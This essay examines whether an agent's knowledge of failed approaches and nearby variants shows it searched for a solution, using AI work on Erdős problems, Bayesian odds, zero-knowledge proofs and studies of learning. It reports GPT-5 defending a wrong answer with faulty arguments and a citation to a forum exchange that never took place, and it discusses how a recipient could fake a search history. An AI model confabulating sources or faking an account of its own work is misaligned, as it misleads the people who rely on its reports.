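# Knowledge of dead ends and nearby variants as evidence that an agent searched for its solution

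## What a search leaves behind and why it might identify the searcher

An agent, whether a person or a computer program, can get the solution to a problem by searching for it or by receiving it ready-made. An agent that searched usually also knows which approaches failed and why, how the solution would change if the problem were slightly different, and the order in which it discovered things. An agent that receives only the finished solution starts without this knowledge. Thesis examiners rely on this difference when they ask a candidate what else she tried. The difference matters more now that language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text, can produce correct solutions to research problems, because the text they learned from may already have contained some of those solutions.

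A correct solution looks the same whoever found it. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of two identical mathematical papers, one written without AI and the other entirely AI-generated. Any difference between them lies outside the text, so closer reading won't reveal it. When someone tells an agent to "work this out yourself", they are asking for both a right answer and a particular way of reaching it. Checking the answer tests only the first, so an agent that looked it up passes as easily as one that worked on it for a week.

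### Ten solutions that already existed

Public confusion of this kind arose in October 2025. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site one evening and noticed problem #339, which looked too approachable to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which returned a reference to a published solution.

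Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then ran the company's GPT-5 model on every problem that the site marked as open, prompting it to search the internet for a solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model found published solutions to ten of them. Finding them was hard. Problem #339 comes from a hundred-page paper with roughly 700 citations, and the answer to #1043 was in a side comment between two theorems, with most of the argument in an earlier paper in German.

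According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke had posted that the ten problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, restated this as a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called that "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found papers he did not know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, that Weil's post disappeared, and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised.

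The Decoder, a technology news site, traced the confusion to the phrase "found solutions", which is true on either reading. The confusion cleared up quickly because Sawhney and Sellke knew what they had asked for and anyone could read the old papers. Without the prompts and the references, a correct solution to #339 would have been equally consistent with both readings.

A messier case followed two months later. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been asking GPT-5.2 for proofs rather than references. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem #333, believing it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts.

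### From copying a proof to recombining techniques

Most real solutions fall somewhere between discovery and copying. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that announcements of AI successes often leave out, among other things, "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, take up Tao's phrase and describe a spectrum. At one end, the solution is already in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data, and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the solution applies or recombines known results and techniques, as much legitimate human research does. They add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls.

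Problem #750 shows how a solution can fall in between. It asks whether there is a graph (a set of points with lines joining some of them) that can't be coloured with finitely many colours without giving two joined points the same colour, yet in which any *m* points include nearly *m*/2 with no lines among them. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper proving that some graphs need infinitely many colours even though any *m* of their points include nearly *m* that can be coloured with just two. The model then observed that the larger of the two colour classes has nearly *m*/2 points and no lines inside it, which answers Erdős's question. Almost all of the solution therefore came from the paper, but Bubeck and colleagues believe the model reached the last, easy step by its own reasoning.

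One way to rule out copying a complete solution is to set only problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom did this with 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. They required each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and gave five models one attempt per conjecture on a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Using open problems does not distinguish between the remaining cases on the spectrum, though. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

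The method also depends on knowing that a problem is open, which can be hard to confirm. In the First Proof project, mathematicians gave AI systems problems that they had solved but not yet published, after testing the questions on language models to check that no answer was already available. Scientific American reports that a partial proof of one problem still turned up in an archived copy of the problem-setter's website. For Erdős problem #728, which an AI system solved in January 2026, a determined search found no earlier solution, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says that nobody can prove there isn't one.

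*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts entries in a community register of AI work on the Erdős problems, with data up to the end of June 2026. About 60 are solutions with little human involvement and no comparable literature. Another 25 or so looked the same until someone found comparable literature. So nearly three in ten of the solutions that first seemed to have no precedent turned out to have one, and that share can only grow as people keep looking.

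### Originators, recipients and the awkward cases

An *originator* is an agent that reached the solution through its own search or derivation. A *recipient* is an agent that got the finished solution from a person, a document, another agent or its own training data. These definitions don't specify whether the solution is new to the world or whether the agent is honest about where the solution came from.

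So an agent that re-derives a known result is an originator. In *Creativity in a nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden similarly distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them (psychological creativity) from ideas that are, so far as anyone knows, new in history (historical creativity), and only psychological creativity matters here.

Sébastien Bubeck's experiment in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* is a good example. The first version of a recent paper proved that a standard optimisation method has a desirable property for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how fast the slope of the function can change. The second version raised the limit to 1.75/*L*, which is the best possible. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked for an improvement. It proved a limit of 1.5/*L* by a different route from the second version's. Bubeck also inspected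 the reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and saw no web search. The weaker result is itself fairly persuasive evidence that the model didn't copy from the second version, since it would presumably have copied the better limit.

Recall is more troublesome, because a model can reproduce something from its training data with no sign that it is doing so. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 for the minimum number of checks an error-correcting code needs to exclude a certain family of patterns on *n* points, a question that had intrigued them for years. The model quickly found that *n* checks are enough, then defended *n* as the exact answer with a string of faulty arguments. One cited a forum exchange that never took place, and another contained the beginnings of the right idea. When the researchers objected, GPT-5 produced an elegant and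 correct proof that at least *n*/2 checks (rounded down) are necessary, and the researchers later showed that this many are also enough. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the lower bound as GPT-5's.

Bubeck and colleagues conclude that the model apparently reproduced Alon's proof without recognising its source, which would make it a recipient rather than an originator. This is uncertain, since two agents can find the same short proof independently. But the case makes it harder to identify originators by their failed attempts, because the session contained many real ones and the final proof was still probably someone else's.

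Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, faced the same difficulty on a larger scale when they ran a Google DeepMind system called Aletheia on 700 problems marked open. They later found counterparts in the literature to four of its correct solutions. They checked Aletheia's reasoning traces for direct copying, found none, and classed the four as independent rediscoveries. They also acknowledge that Aletheia could have picked up the solutions in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". One of the four, problem #397, is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, which is the kind of material a model might have trained on. A trace with no sign of copying can rule out that the model looked up the answer during the run, but not that it learned the answer in training.

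Asking the model doesn't help much either. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) describes how a user asks a model about a result and declares it new after the model reports that its search did not find it.

When a solver gets a hint, part of the solution comes from whoever gave it. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, and after five minutes it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a fresh session, he first gave it the much simpler flat-space version, which it solved, and then repeated the original question, which it answered correctly. The warm-up contained no black-hole result, but Lupsasca already knew the black-hole answer when he chose it as the starting point. It seems fairest to credit the model with the calculation and Lupsasca with the starting point. An examiner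 could reasonably ask the model about the calculation, but not how it came to think of flat space.

Finally, an agent can originate a solution on its first try. It then has no failures to report, and an examiner who insists on hearing about some will wrongly deny it credit. How often this happens depends on what counts as a try. GPT-6 Astra resolved both of its benchmark conjectures in the one attempt that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed for each, but those attempts took 15 and 16 hours, long enough to try and abandon many ideas.

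### Four byproducts in one small problem

*Search byproducts* are what a search leaves besides the solution. There are four, and a problem small enough to solve by hand illustrates each. The problem is to find the smallest *n*, counting up from 0, for which *n*² + *n* + 41 is not prime. The values for *n* = 0, 1 and 2 are 41, 43 and 47, and every value is prime through *n* = 39, which gives 1601. At *n* = 40 the value is 1681 = 41², so the answer is 40.

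- *Dead ends* are approaches that an agent tried, or could have tried, and that do not solve the problem. Here they are the forty values from 0 to 39.
- *Reasons for failure* explain why each dead end is one. The value 39 fails because 1601 is prime, and establishing that by hand means dividing by the twelve primes up to 37.
- *Knowledge of nearby variants* is knowing what happens after a change to one condition, number or goal of the problem, such as putting another number in place of 41.
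- The *order of discovery* is the sequence in which the agent found things out. Someone counting upwards meets 1601 just before the answer. Someone else might notice first that *n* = 41 must give a multiple of 41, and work downwards from there.

A brute-force searcher, who tries every value in turn, has seen all forty primes and remembers trying every prime up to 37 on 1681 before finding that 41 divides it. She may not know why the run of primes lasted so long or why it ended where it did.

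Someone who was told only "40" can infer the whole list of dead ends. The question asks for the *smallest* such *n*, so the answer implies that every value from 0 to 39 gives a prime. If an examiner asks what happened at 39, a little arithmetic yields 1601. The answer doesn't include the order of discovery, but "I counted up from zero" is not hard to invent. The *faking cost*, meaning the time, computation or money that a recipient needs to answer as an originator would, is a few seconds per question.

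Someone who was told both the answer, 40, and the reason for it knows that *n*² + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1), so at *n* = 40 the expression *n*² + *n* + 41 becomes 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41. He can explain why the expression fails to give a prime at 40 better than the woman who found the answer. To explain why it doesn't fail at any smaller *n*, he needs either the forty checks or a much deeper fact about numbers built from the square root of −163. Still, he will probably do better than she does if the examiner asks for explanations.

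This problem is therefore a poor test for detecting a recipient, because the question and answer together determine all the dead ends. That is seldom true of research problems. Nobody could work out from Alon's theorem which faulty arguments GPT-5 would produce on the way to it. A recipient who wants to describe the failures behind such a result has to repeat some of the search or make something up, which is why byproducts might identify the searcher.

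Finished work keeps some traces of the search. Tao points out that human proofs show a "natural friction" where the author struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. Someone who was merely given the proof can read those traces too. Heavy polishing by AI may remove them, and Tao finds current AI tools quite opaque about how they reach their solutions.

### Having, understanding and originating

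The brute-force searcher and the well-informed recipient show that having a solution, understanding it and having originated it are different things, though people often confuse them. To *have* a solution is to be able to state it. To *understand* it is to be able to explain why it works and put it to further use. To have *originated* it is to have reached it by one's own search. An agent can come to understand a solution at any time, even long after receiving it from someone else, but later study can't change whether the agent originated it.

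Some people who use language models to solve Erdős problems understand the results much better than others. Liam Price has solutions that he does not understand. By his own assessment, he does not know enough mathematics to verify them, and he depends on others to check them. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, works through a model's ideas until he understands them, then simplifies and generalises them. He told Quanta Magazine that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers because the ideas were not his, though he considers his finished proofs simpler and more general than ChatGPT's.

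Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result without being able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. This is a sensible defence against proofs that no human can explain. Tao does not claim that it tests where a proof came from, and it would fail as such a test, because van Doorn could presumably give an excellent talk even though a model gave him the idea. A test of origin needs questions that he could not answer however long he studied the finished proof, such as what the model tried and dropped before it reached that idea.

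## How much weight the answers can bear

Even well-chosen questions don't cleanly separate originators from recipients, because originators forget things and recipients study or guess. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked students in an introductory course about small programs they had just submitted, and a third struggled to explain their own code. An examiner will usually get a mixture of good and poor answers and must decide how far they should change her mind.

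Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

posterior odds of origination = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the odds, before anyone asks a question, that the agent is an originator rather than a recipient. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that an originator would give the agent's set of answers, divided by the probability that a recipient would give the same set. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%.

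### Eight good answers out of ten

Suppose the examiner asks ten questions about dead ends and nearby variants, and the agent answers eight of them well. An originator answers each question well with probability 0.8. An unprepared recipient, who knows the solution and little else, manages 0.4. Suppose also that the answers are independent, meaning that for either type of agent, doing well on one question doesn't change the chance of doing well on another. Each good answer then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each poor one multiplies them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3:

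(0.8/0.4)⁸ × (0.2/0.6)² = 256/9 ≈ 28

If the odds were even beforehand, they are now 28 to 1, and the probability that the agent is an originator is about 97%.

A recipient who has prepared might answer each question well with probability 0.75. The same eight good answers now give

(0.8/0.75)⁸ × (0.2/0.25)² ≈ 1.68 × 0.64 ≈ 1.07

and even odds become a probability of about 52%. The examiner has heard an impressive performance and learned almost nothing from it. Ten good answers out of ten would only get her to 66%.

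These probabilities are invented, but 0.8 is not unreasonably low for an originator. In *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023) asked students deliberately simple questions about their own code, and 27% of those whose programs worked still got at least one wrong.

The recipient's figure depends on which recipients you test. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) questioned 31 researchers about one of their own papers and one unfamiliar paper. The scores separated the two with an AUC of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper is higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. That is a good result against someone like the 0.4 recipient, but it doesn't show how someone would do after a week of studying another person's paper in order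 to pass. Payan and colleagues hope that such exams will make authors study their manuscripts more carefully, but careful study can also turn a 0.4 recipient into a 0.75 recipient. They present the exam as evidence of understanding, and accept that an expert who didn't write the paper may pass it.

The examiner usually doesn't know whether a recipient would have prepared, so she has to average over both possibilities. If only one recipient in ten prepares, the ratio for eight good answers falls from 28 to about 8, because three quarters of the recipients who answer that well have prepared. If half prepare, it falls to about 2.

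### Priors and overlapping questions

Assuming even odds is convenient but often wrong. A likelihood ratio of 28 raises the probability that an agent is an originator to 76% if one agent in ten is an originator to begin with, but only to 22% if one in a hundred is. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through the same problem for software that flags AI-written essays. Suppose it flags 95% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, a flagged essay is AI-written with probability 95%. If only 1% are, 10,000 essays yield 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so the probability is only 16%.

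A track record can help set the prior. For example, the community register of AI work on the Erdős problems gives a rate at which apparently new solutions turn out to have precedents. This rate is a better starting point than a guess, though it isn't exactly what an examiner needs, because a solver may never have seen the earlier work.

Multiplying the ratios also assumed that the questions were independent, but real questions overlap. Suppose the ten questions are really five, each asked twice in different words, so that anyone who gets one version right also gets the other right. Eight good answers out of ten then amount to four out of five, and the ratio against an unprepared recipient is 2⁴ × 1/3 ≈ 5.3, which turns even odds into a probability of 84%. An examiner who multiplied all ten ratios would get 28 instead and be far too confident.

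Overlap can be useful if it affects originators and recipients differently. An originator's accounts of a single failed approach should agree however the examiner phrases the question, whereas a recipient who is improvising may contradict himself. The examiner then has to estimate how likely each type is to give that combination of answers, which is harder than scoring the answers one at a time.

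### The most any judge can achieve

With equal priors, the *total variation distance* between the originator's answers and the recipient's sets an exact limit on how often a perfect judge could be right. This distance is half the sum, over every possible set of answers, of the absolute difference between its probability from an originator and its probability from a recipient. It is 0 if the two types answer identically and 1 if no set of answers could come from both.

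Schnell gives the derivation for human and AI-written texts, and it carries over directly. For each possible set of answers, the best judge names whichever type is more likely to produce it. With equal priors she is then wrong with half the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller probabilities add up to 1 minus the total variation distance (TV), so

highest possible accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

For one question from the example, the distance between an originator and an unprepared recipient is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so no judge can be right more than 70% of the time. With ten independent questions, the distance grows to 0.82 and the limit to 91%. Against a prepared recipient, the limit is 52.5% with one question and about 58% with ten, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These limits apply to even the best judge, because originators and recipients can give the same answers.

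More questions can, in principle, distinguish an originator from a prepared recipient. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if two sources differ at all, enough independent samples will tell them apart, with the total variation distance approaching 1 exponentially fast. But if the originator still answers 80% of questions well, it takes about 480 questions to reach the same likelihood ratio against a prepared recipient that ten questions reached against an unprepared one. I doubt many searches contain 480 unrelated things to ask about.

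Better questions are more promising. Schnell points out that a detector given a finished essay can use only the evidence in it, while an interviewer can choose questions on which the two types should differ. The interviewer can also choose each question based on the previous answers. Adapting the questions can't lower the best achievable accuracy, because the interviewer could still use a fixed list.

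### Transcripts that anyone could write

Cryptographers have studied the extreme case in which a forged record is indistinguishable from a genuine one. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One of the paper's protocols uses square roots in modular arithmetic.

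Take remainders after division by 77. There, 23 has the square root 10, because 10² = 100 and 100 leaves remainder 23. With numbers this small anyone can find the root. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to find one without factorising the divisor, so the root can serve as a secret. A prover who knows it proceeds in rounds:

1. She picks a random number, say 5, and sends the verifier its square, 25.
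2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for a square root either of 25 or of 25 × 23.
3. She replies with 5 or with 5 × 10 = 50, depending on the request, and the verifier squares the reply to check it.

Anyone who could meet both requests could divide one reply by the other and get the secret, since 50/5 = 10. A cheat can therefore prepare for only one of them, and half the time the verifier will ask for the other. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if 23 had no square root, no prover could pass a round more than half the time. The chance of surviving twenty rounds by luck is less than one in a million.

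Suppose the verifier shows a friend the written record of the exchange. The friend has no reason to be impressed, because the verifier could have produced the record alone by working backwards. He first chooses a request for a root of the opening number times 23, and a reply of 3. Then he looks for an opening number that fits. Since 3² = 9, and 64 × 23 also leaves remainder 9, he writes down 64. The forged record passes every check, and if he chooses the requests and replies at random, his forgeries have exactly the same distribution as genuine records. Goldwasser and colleagues use this possibility to define zero knowledge, which means that the verifier could have quickly generated everything he sees by himself.

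A written account of a search has the same weakness whenever a recipient can compose it by working backwards from the solution. Even a detailed, error-free account can then have a likelihood ratio of 1. The live exchange is convincing because the prover commits to 25 before she learns what the verifier will ask. An interview can be convincing in a similar way, though less so, if the questions are unpredictable and allow little time to answer, provided that a recipient can't work out the answers on the spot.

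The total variation limit also assumes a judge with unlimited time. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish between records that no judge could ever tell apart and records that no judge could tell apart in a reasonable time. Encrypted zeros and encrypted ones differ completely, but a good cipher makes the difference impractical to find. An examiner with an hour may therefore fall well short of the limit.

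The live protocol still shows only that the prover has a proof, not how they got it. Blum's *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1986) describes zero-knowledge proofs as highly convincing evidence that the prover knows a proof, while revealing nothing else about it. Someone who had copied the proof from a colleague's notebook could give the same demonstration.

### When faking costs more than passing is worth

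A recipient who could fake the answers may decide it isn't worth the trouble. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when this reluctance makes a signal informative. In his main example, an employer can observe an applicant's education but not whether their productivity is 1 or 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises an applicant's pay by 1.

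The less productive applicants stay out if *y*\* is more than 1, and the more productive ones qualify if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. Everyone qualifies if the threshold is below 1, and nobody does if it is above 2. Spence stresses that this only works if the signal is easier to acquire for the people it is meant to identify.

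For a test of origin, the condition is

originator's cost of passing < value of passing < recipient's faking cost

Suppose an originator can prepare for an interview with $50 of her time, and a recipient would need $2,000 of computation to do as well. If passing is worth $500, the interview separates them, because only the originator gains by preparing. With a $10,000 prize, the recipient would gain by preparing too, so the same interview would no longer separate them.

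Language models have already made one signal of this kind unreliable. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work. Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal to a job took effort, and the degree of tailoring predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Employers valued a one-standard-deviation improvement in tailoring as much as a $26 reduction in the bid, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion. In a simulation with the signal removed entirely, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

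Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them from letters written with it. Employers instead put more weight on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake but don't help newcomers much.

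Faking a search history is a different task from writing a cover letter, so how well language models do it needs to be measured separately. Evidence can also be designed so that producing it takes a lot of work, as with the near-miss hashes that cryptocurrency miners use to show how much guessing they have done.

### Origin is a fact about the past

One philosophical objection to this whole approach is that an agent's answers depend only on its present state and the examiner's questions, while whether it originated a solution is a fact about its past. Two agents in the same state will answer every question alike, even if only one of them originated the solution.

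In Donald Davidson's Swampman story, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces him to his elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson held that Swampman couldn't recognise or remember the friends, because he had never met them. If Davidson had proved a theorem the week before, Swampman would describe all the dead ends without having tried any of them. His answers would have the same probability distribution as Davidson's, so even a year of interviews couldn't show which of them had done the search.

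No interview can prove origin, as the objection says, but a test of origin needs only a reliable correlation between having searched and being able to answer. Davidson also discusses sunburn, which raises the same difficulty. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, and a burn with another cause could leave the skin in exactly the same condition. Doctors still diagnose sunburn from the skin because such perfect imitations are rare. Swampman is likewise improbable enough to ignore.

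Replicas are more realistic for software, since anyone with access to a program and its memory can copy both. An interview can't establish which copy did the searching. Experimenters can also change a model's claims about its past by altering part of its internal state. In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a language model's reply, and the model's later response described the word as an accident. When they also altered the model's earlier internal activity to represent bread, its response described the word as intended.

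Without such interference, a model's state carries some information about what it wrote. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants are much less uncertain about what comes next when continuing their own text than when continuing someone else's. They trace part of this difference to an internal measure of how surprising the text is to the model. This measure is a usable clue to whether the model wrote the text, though presumably a weak one when someone else supplies text the model would have written anyway.

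Preparation is a much more common threat to the correlation than lightning. The concealed information test, used to question crime suspects, shows how much preparation can weaken it. Each question offers one true detail of the crime among several false ones, and the examiner measures bodily reactions such as skin conductance. A guilty person tends to react more strongly to the true details, while an innocent person can't tell which they are. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, describes an early experiment with staged crimes that detected 88% of the guilty participants and wrongly accused none of the innocent ones. As long as the details stay secret, the risk to an innocent suspect depends only on the number of questions and options. With six questions of five options each, an innocent suspect has a one in 15,625 chance of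 reacting most strongly to the true detail every time.

Once innocent people learn the details, that protection disappears. In some experiments, the test still distinguished informed innocents from the guilty. In two others, it could not when given immediately after the staged crime. A delay helped, because the informed innocents forgot more than the guilty did. Ben-Shakhar concludes that nobody should use the test when the critical details have leaked.

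Correct answers about dead ends and nearby variants are not good evidence of a search when someone who was given the solution could have learned them from a published account of the failed attempts, a leaked list of questions, or enough study to work them out. A recipient who has prepared in this way is like an innocent suspect who has learned the details of a crime. Waiting a month before asking the questions might expose a person who had crammed, but not a program that can reread its notes.

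Even without a leak, the ability to explain a piece of work is an imperfect sign of having produced it. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI-run examination in which students answer questions about programs they have submitted. One student scored 92 for explaining code that looked machine-generated. Another couldn't explain a line of their own script and scored 69. The examination's designers keep authorship out of the grade, which seems wise.

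### Running the search again

A recipient can always answer the questions, however obscure, by running the search again, so the expected effort of faking the answers can't exceed that of a fresh search. It will usually be lower, because the recipient already knows that a solution exists and what it looks like, and he can skip any part of the search that the examiner is unlikely to ask about.

A recipient of the solution to the *n*² + *n* + 41 problem would need at most an afternoon's arithmetic to repeat the search. For the conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom gave to language models, another attempt would cost up to $300 and might well fail. A *successful* repeat could therefore cost many times more on average, and perhaps more than the originator spent if she was lucky. Spence's condition still applies, so questions about the search can't keep out a determined recipient if passing is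 worth more than the effort and money a fresh search takes.

It is debatable whether an agent that has repeated the search is still a recipient. Suppose an agent searches without using the solution it was given and arrives at it anyway. It has reached the solution through its own search, so it now counts as an originator, and the examiner is right to pass it. A computer program can literally search without the solution if someone restarts it from a copy saved before it received the solution.

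Suppose an agent is given the solution and, while consulting it, tries some wrong approaches so that it has failures to report. Its dead ends are real, but it did not reach the solution by searching, so I would still call it a recipient. The distinction depends on whether its later search would have found the solution if nobody had supplied it. People judge this poorly in their own case because an idea seems obvious once they have seen it, and an interviewer has even less evidence.

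How much this matters depends on why the examiner is asking. If she wants to know whether an agent can solve such problems, a genuine second search is as good as a first. But if she wants to know whether a student looked up the answer after promising not to, a student who broke the promise may still pass the interview by doing a second search afterwards.

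## Asking which approaches failed and why

Questions about dead ends are useful only if an agent learns things by searching for a solution that it would not learn by being given one. Education researchers have tested something close to this by comparing students who struggle with a problem before a lesson with students who study other people's struggles or go straight to the lesson. Students who struggle first do seem to learn something the others don't, but the difference is less reliable than an examiner would want.

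### Learning from one's own failures

Manu Kapur, who studies how people learn mathematics, gave teenagers in Singapore the yearly goal totals of three football players over twenty years. He asked them to invent a number that measures how consistent each player was. The textbook answer is the standard deviation, which the students had not yet learned. Groups typically invented six or seven measures, and in two of the experiments no group found the standard deviation.

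*Learning from productive failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes a comparison involving 136 students. Some invented their own measures, while the others evaluated the six measures that earlier students had proposed most often. Everyone then had the same lesson on the standard deviation. The students who had invented their own failed measures later understood the concept better and applied it better to new problems, and they were no worse at routine calculation.

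*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) gives fuller figures for a similar experiment, in which 31 students invented measures and 23 evaluated them. To help the evaluators, the researchers rewrote the flawed measures as clear worked examples and checked that each group understood them. One part of the final test asked students to judge flawed measures, which is close to what an examiner would ask about a dead end. The inventors averaged 4.77 out of 10 on that part and the evaluators 3.44. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen inventor would beat a randomly chosen evaluator about three times in four.

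Each group in that experiment was a single school class, so the classes may have differed in other ways. Kapur reports the same ranking from a later randomised experiment in which students worked alone. They learned most from their own failures, less from other people's, and least from a lesson with no failures beforehand.

Other researchers have not always found this advantage. *Productive versus vicarious failure* (2022) reports that watching another student's attempts prepared students for a lesson as well as making their own. In a related German experiment, students who watched a recording of someone's whole attempt, including the spoken reasoning, understood the concept better than students who had tried the problem themselves. So although a recipient who got only the solution has no failures to describe, one who got a recording of the entire search may know the failures as well as the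 searcher does.

In *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, Klahr and Nigam (2004) asked whether people who discover a method use it better than people who learn it from a teacher. Their 112 participants, aged about 8 to 10, rolled balls down ramps to find out what makes a ball travel further. The method was to change only one thing at a time. Some children saw good and bad experiments and heard why each was good or bad. The others designed experiments without feedback. Eight children already knew the method. Among the rest, 40 of the 52 who were taught the method mastered it, compared with 12 of the 52 who had to discover it.

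A week later, the children criticised two flawed science-fair posters. Those who had discovered the method made 13.8 valid criticisms on average, and those who had mastered it through teaching made 12.5, a difference that is not statistically significant. Children who hadn't mastered the method made eight or nine. Because there were only 12 discoverers, the standard errors are compatible with discoverers making anywhere from about two fewer criticisms than the taught children to about four more, and four is roughly the gap between children who mastered the method and children who didn't. Kuhn and Dean (2005) also object that Klahr and Nigam did not report whether the children kept using the method when nobody told them to.

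An examiner who asks an agent to apply its solution will mostly learn whether the agent has mastered that solution. The Singapore results suggest that asking about flawed approaches would be better, although no student in these tests had to recall their own failed attempts.

### Mistaking someone else's idea for one's own

People often have to judge whether they thought of something themselves or heard it somewhere. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), an influential account of how they do this, proposes that they often have to infer where a memory came from based on what it is like. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* explains that memories of one's own thinking typically contain more traces of mental work and fewer sights and sounds than memories of outside events. Someone who remembers struggling towards an idea will therefore tend to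 conclude that it was theirs.

This inference can go wrong. People sometimes mistake a remembered idea for a new one of their own, which psychologists call *cryptomnesia*, or unconscious plagiarism. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports that distraction and other factors affect how often people do this.

People are much more likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own if they have worked on it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had groups of four students take turns suggesting unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Each student then wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, including other people's. A week later, the students tried to list only the ideas they had suggested. Someone else had suggested about one in six of the listed ideas that the student had neither improved nor imagined in use, but more than one in three of those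 the student had improved. Perfect and Stark think this happens because improving an idea leaves much the same mental traces as inventing it. The effect persisted in earlier experiments that offered people money to avoid the mistake.

An agent who was given a solution and has spent weeks simplifying and extending it may sincerely believe that he found it. He will also have real dead ends to describe from his work on the extensions. The examiner should ask about failures that came *before* the agent had a working solution, and should not treat his sincerity as evidence that he searched for it.

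### Six questions in order

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a student worked out the standard deviation for the football problem himself. Before the interview, she tries the problem, or has a colleague try it, and lists some approaches that fail and some that work. Then she asks:

1. Which approaches did you try that didn't work?
2. Where did each one go wrong, and how did you notice?
3. Did you keep anything from it?
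4. Would it have worked to compare each player's best and worst years? (It would not.)
5. Would it have worked to take the average distance from the player's mean, ignoring plus and minus signs? (It would.)
6. Can you show me one of these failures happening?

The order matters because the later questions give information away. If she mentions best and worst years at the start, she learns nothing from hearing about them later.

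Asking an agent to list its failed approaches without hints separates an agent that remembers failures from one that has to invent them. The examiner should count distinct approaches, so that a long description of one doesn't outweigh short descriptions of three. She should also discount approaches that anyone would think of.

AI agents in particular tend to have the same ideas. *The Life of a Negative Result* describes an experiment in which the company Prime Intellect had 18 AI models try to speed up another model's training. Across 153 runs, the models' ideas overlapped heavily, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. A model that hadn't done the search could probably have guessed many of the others' failures.

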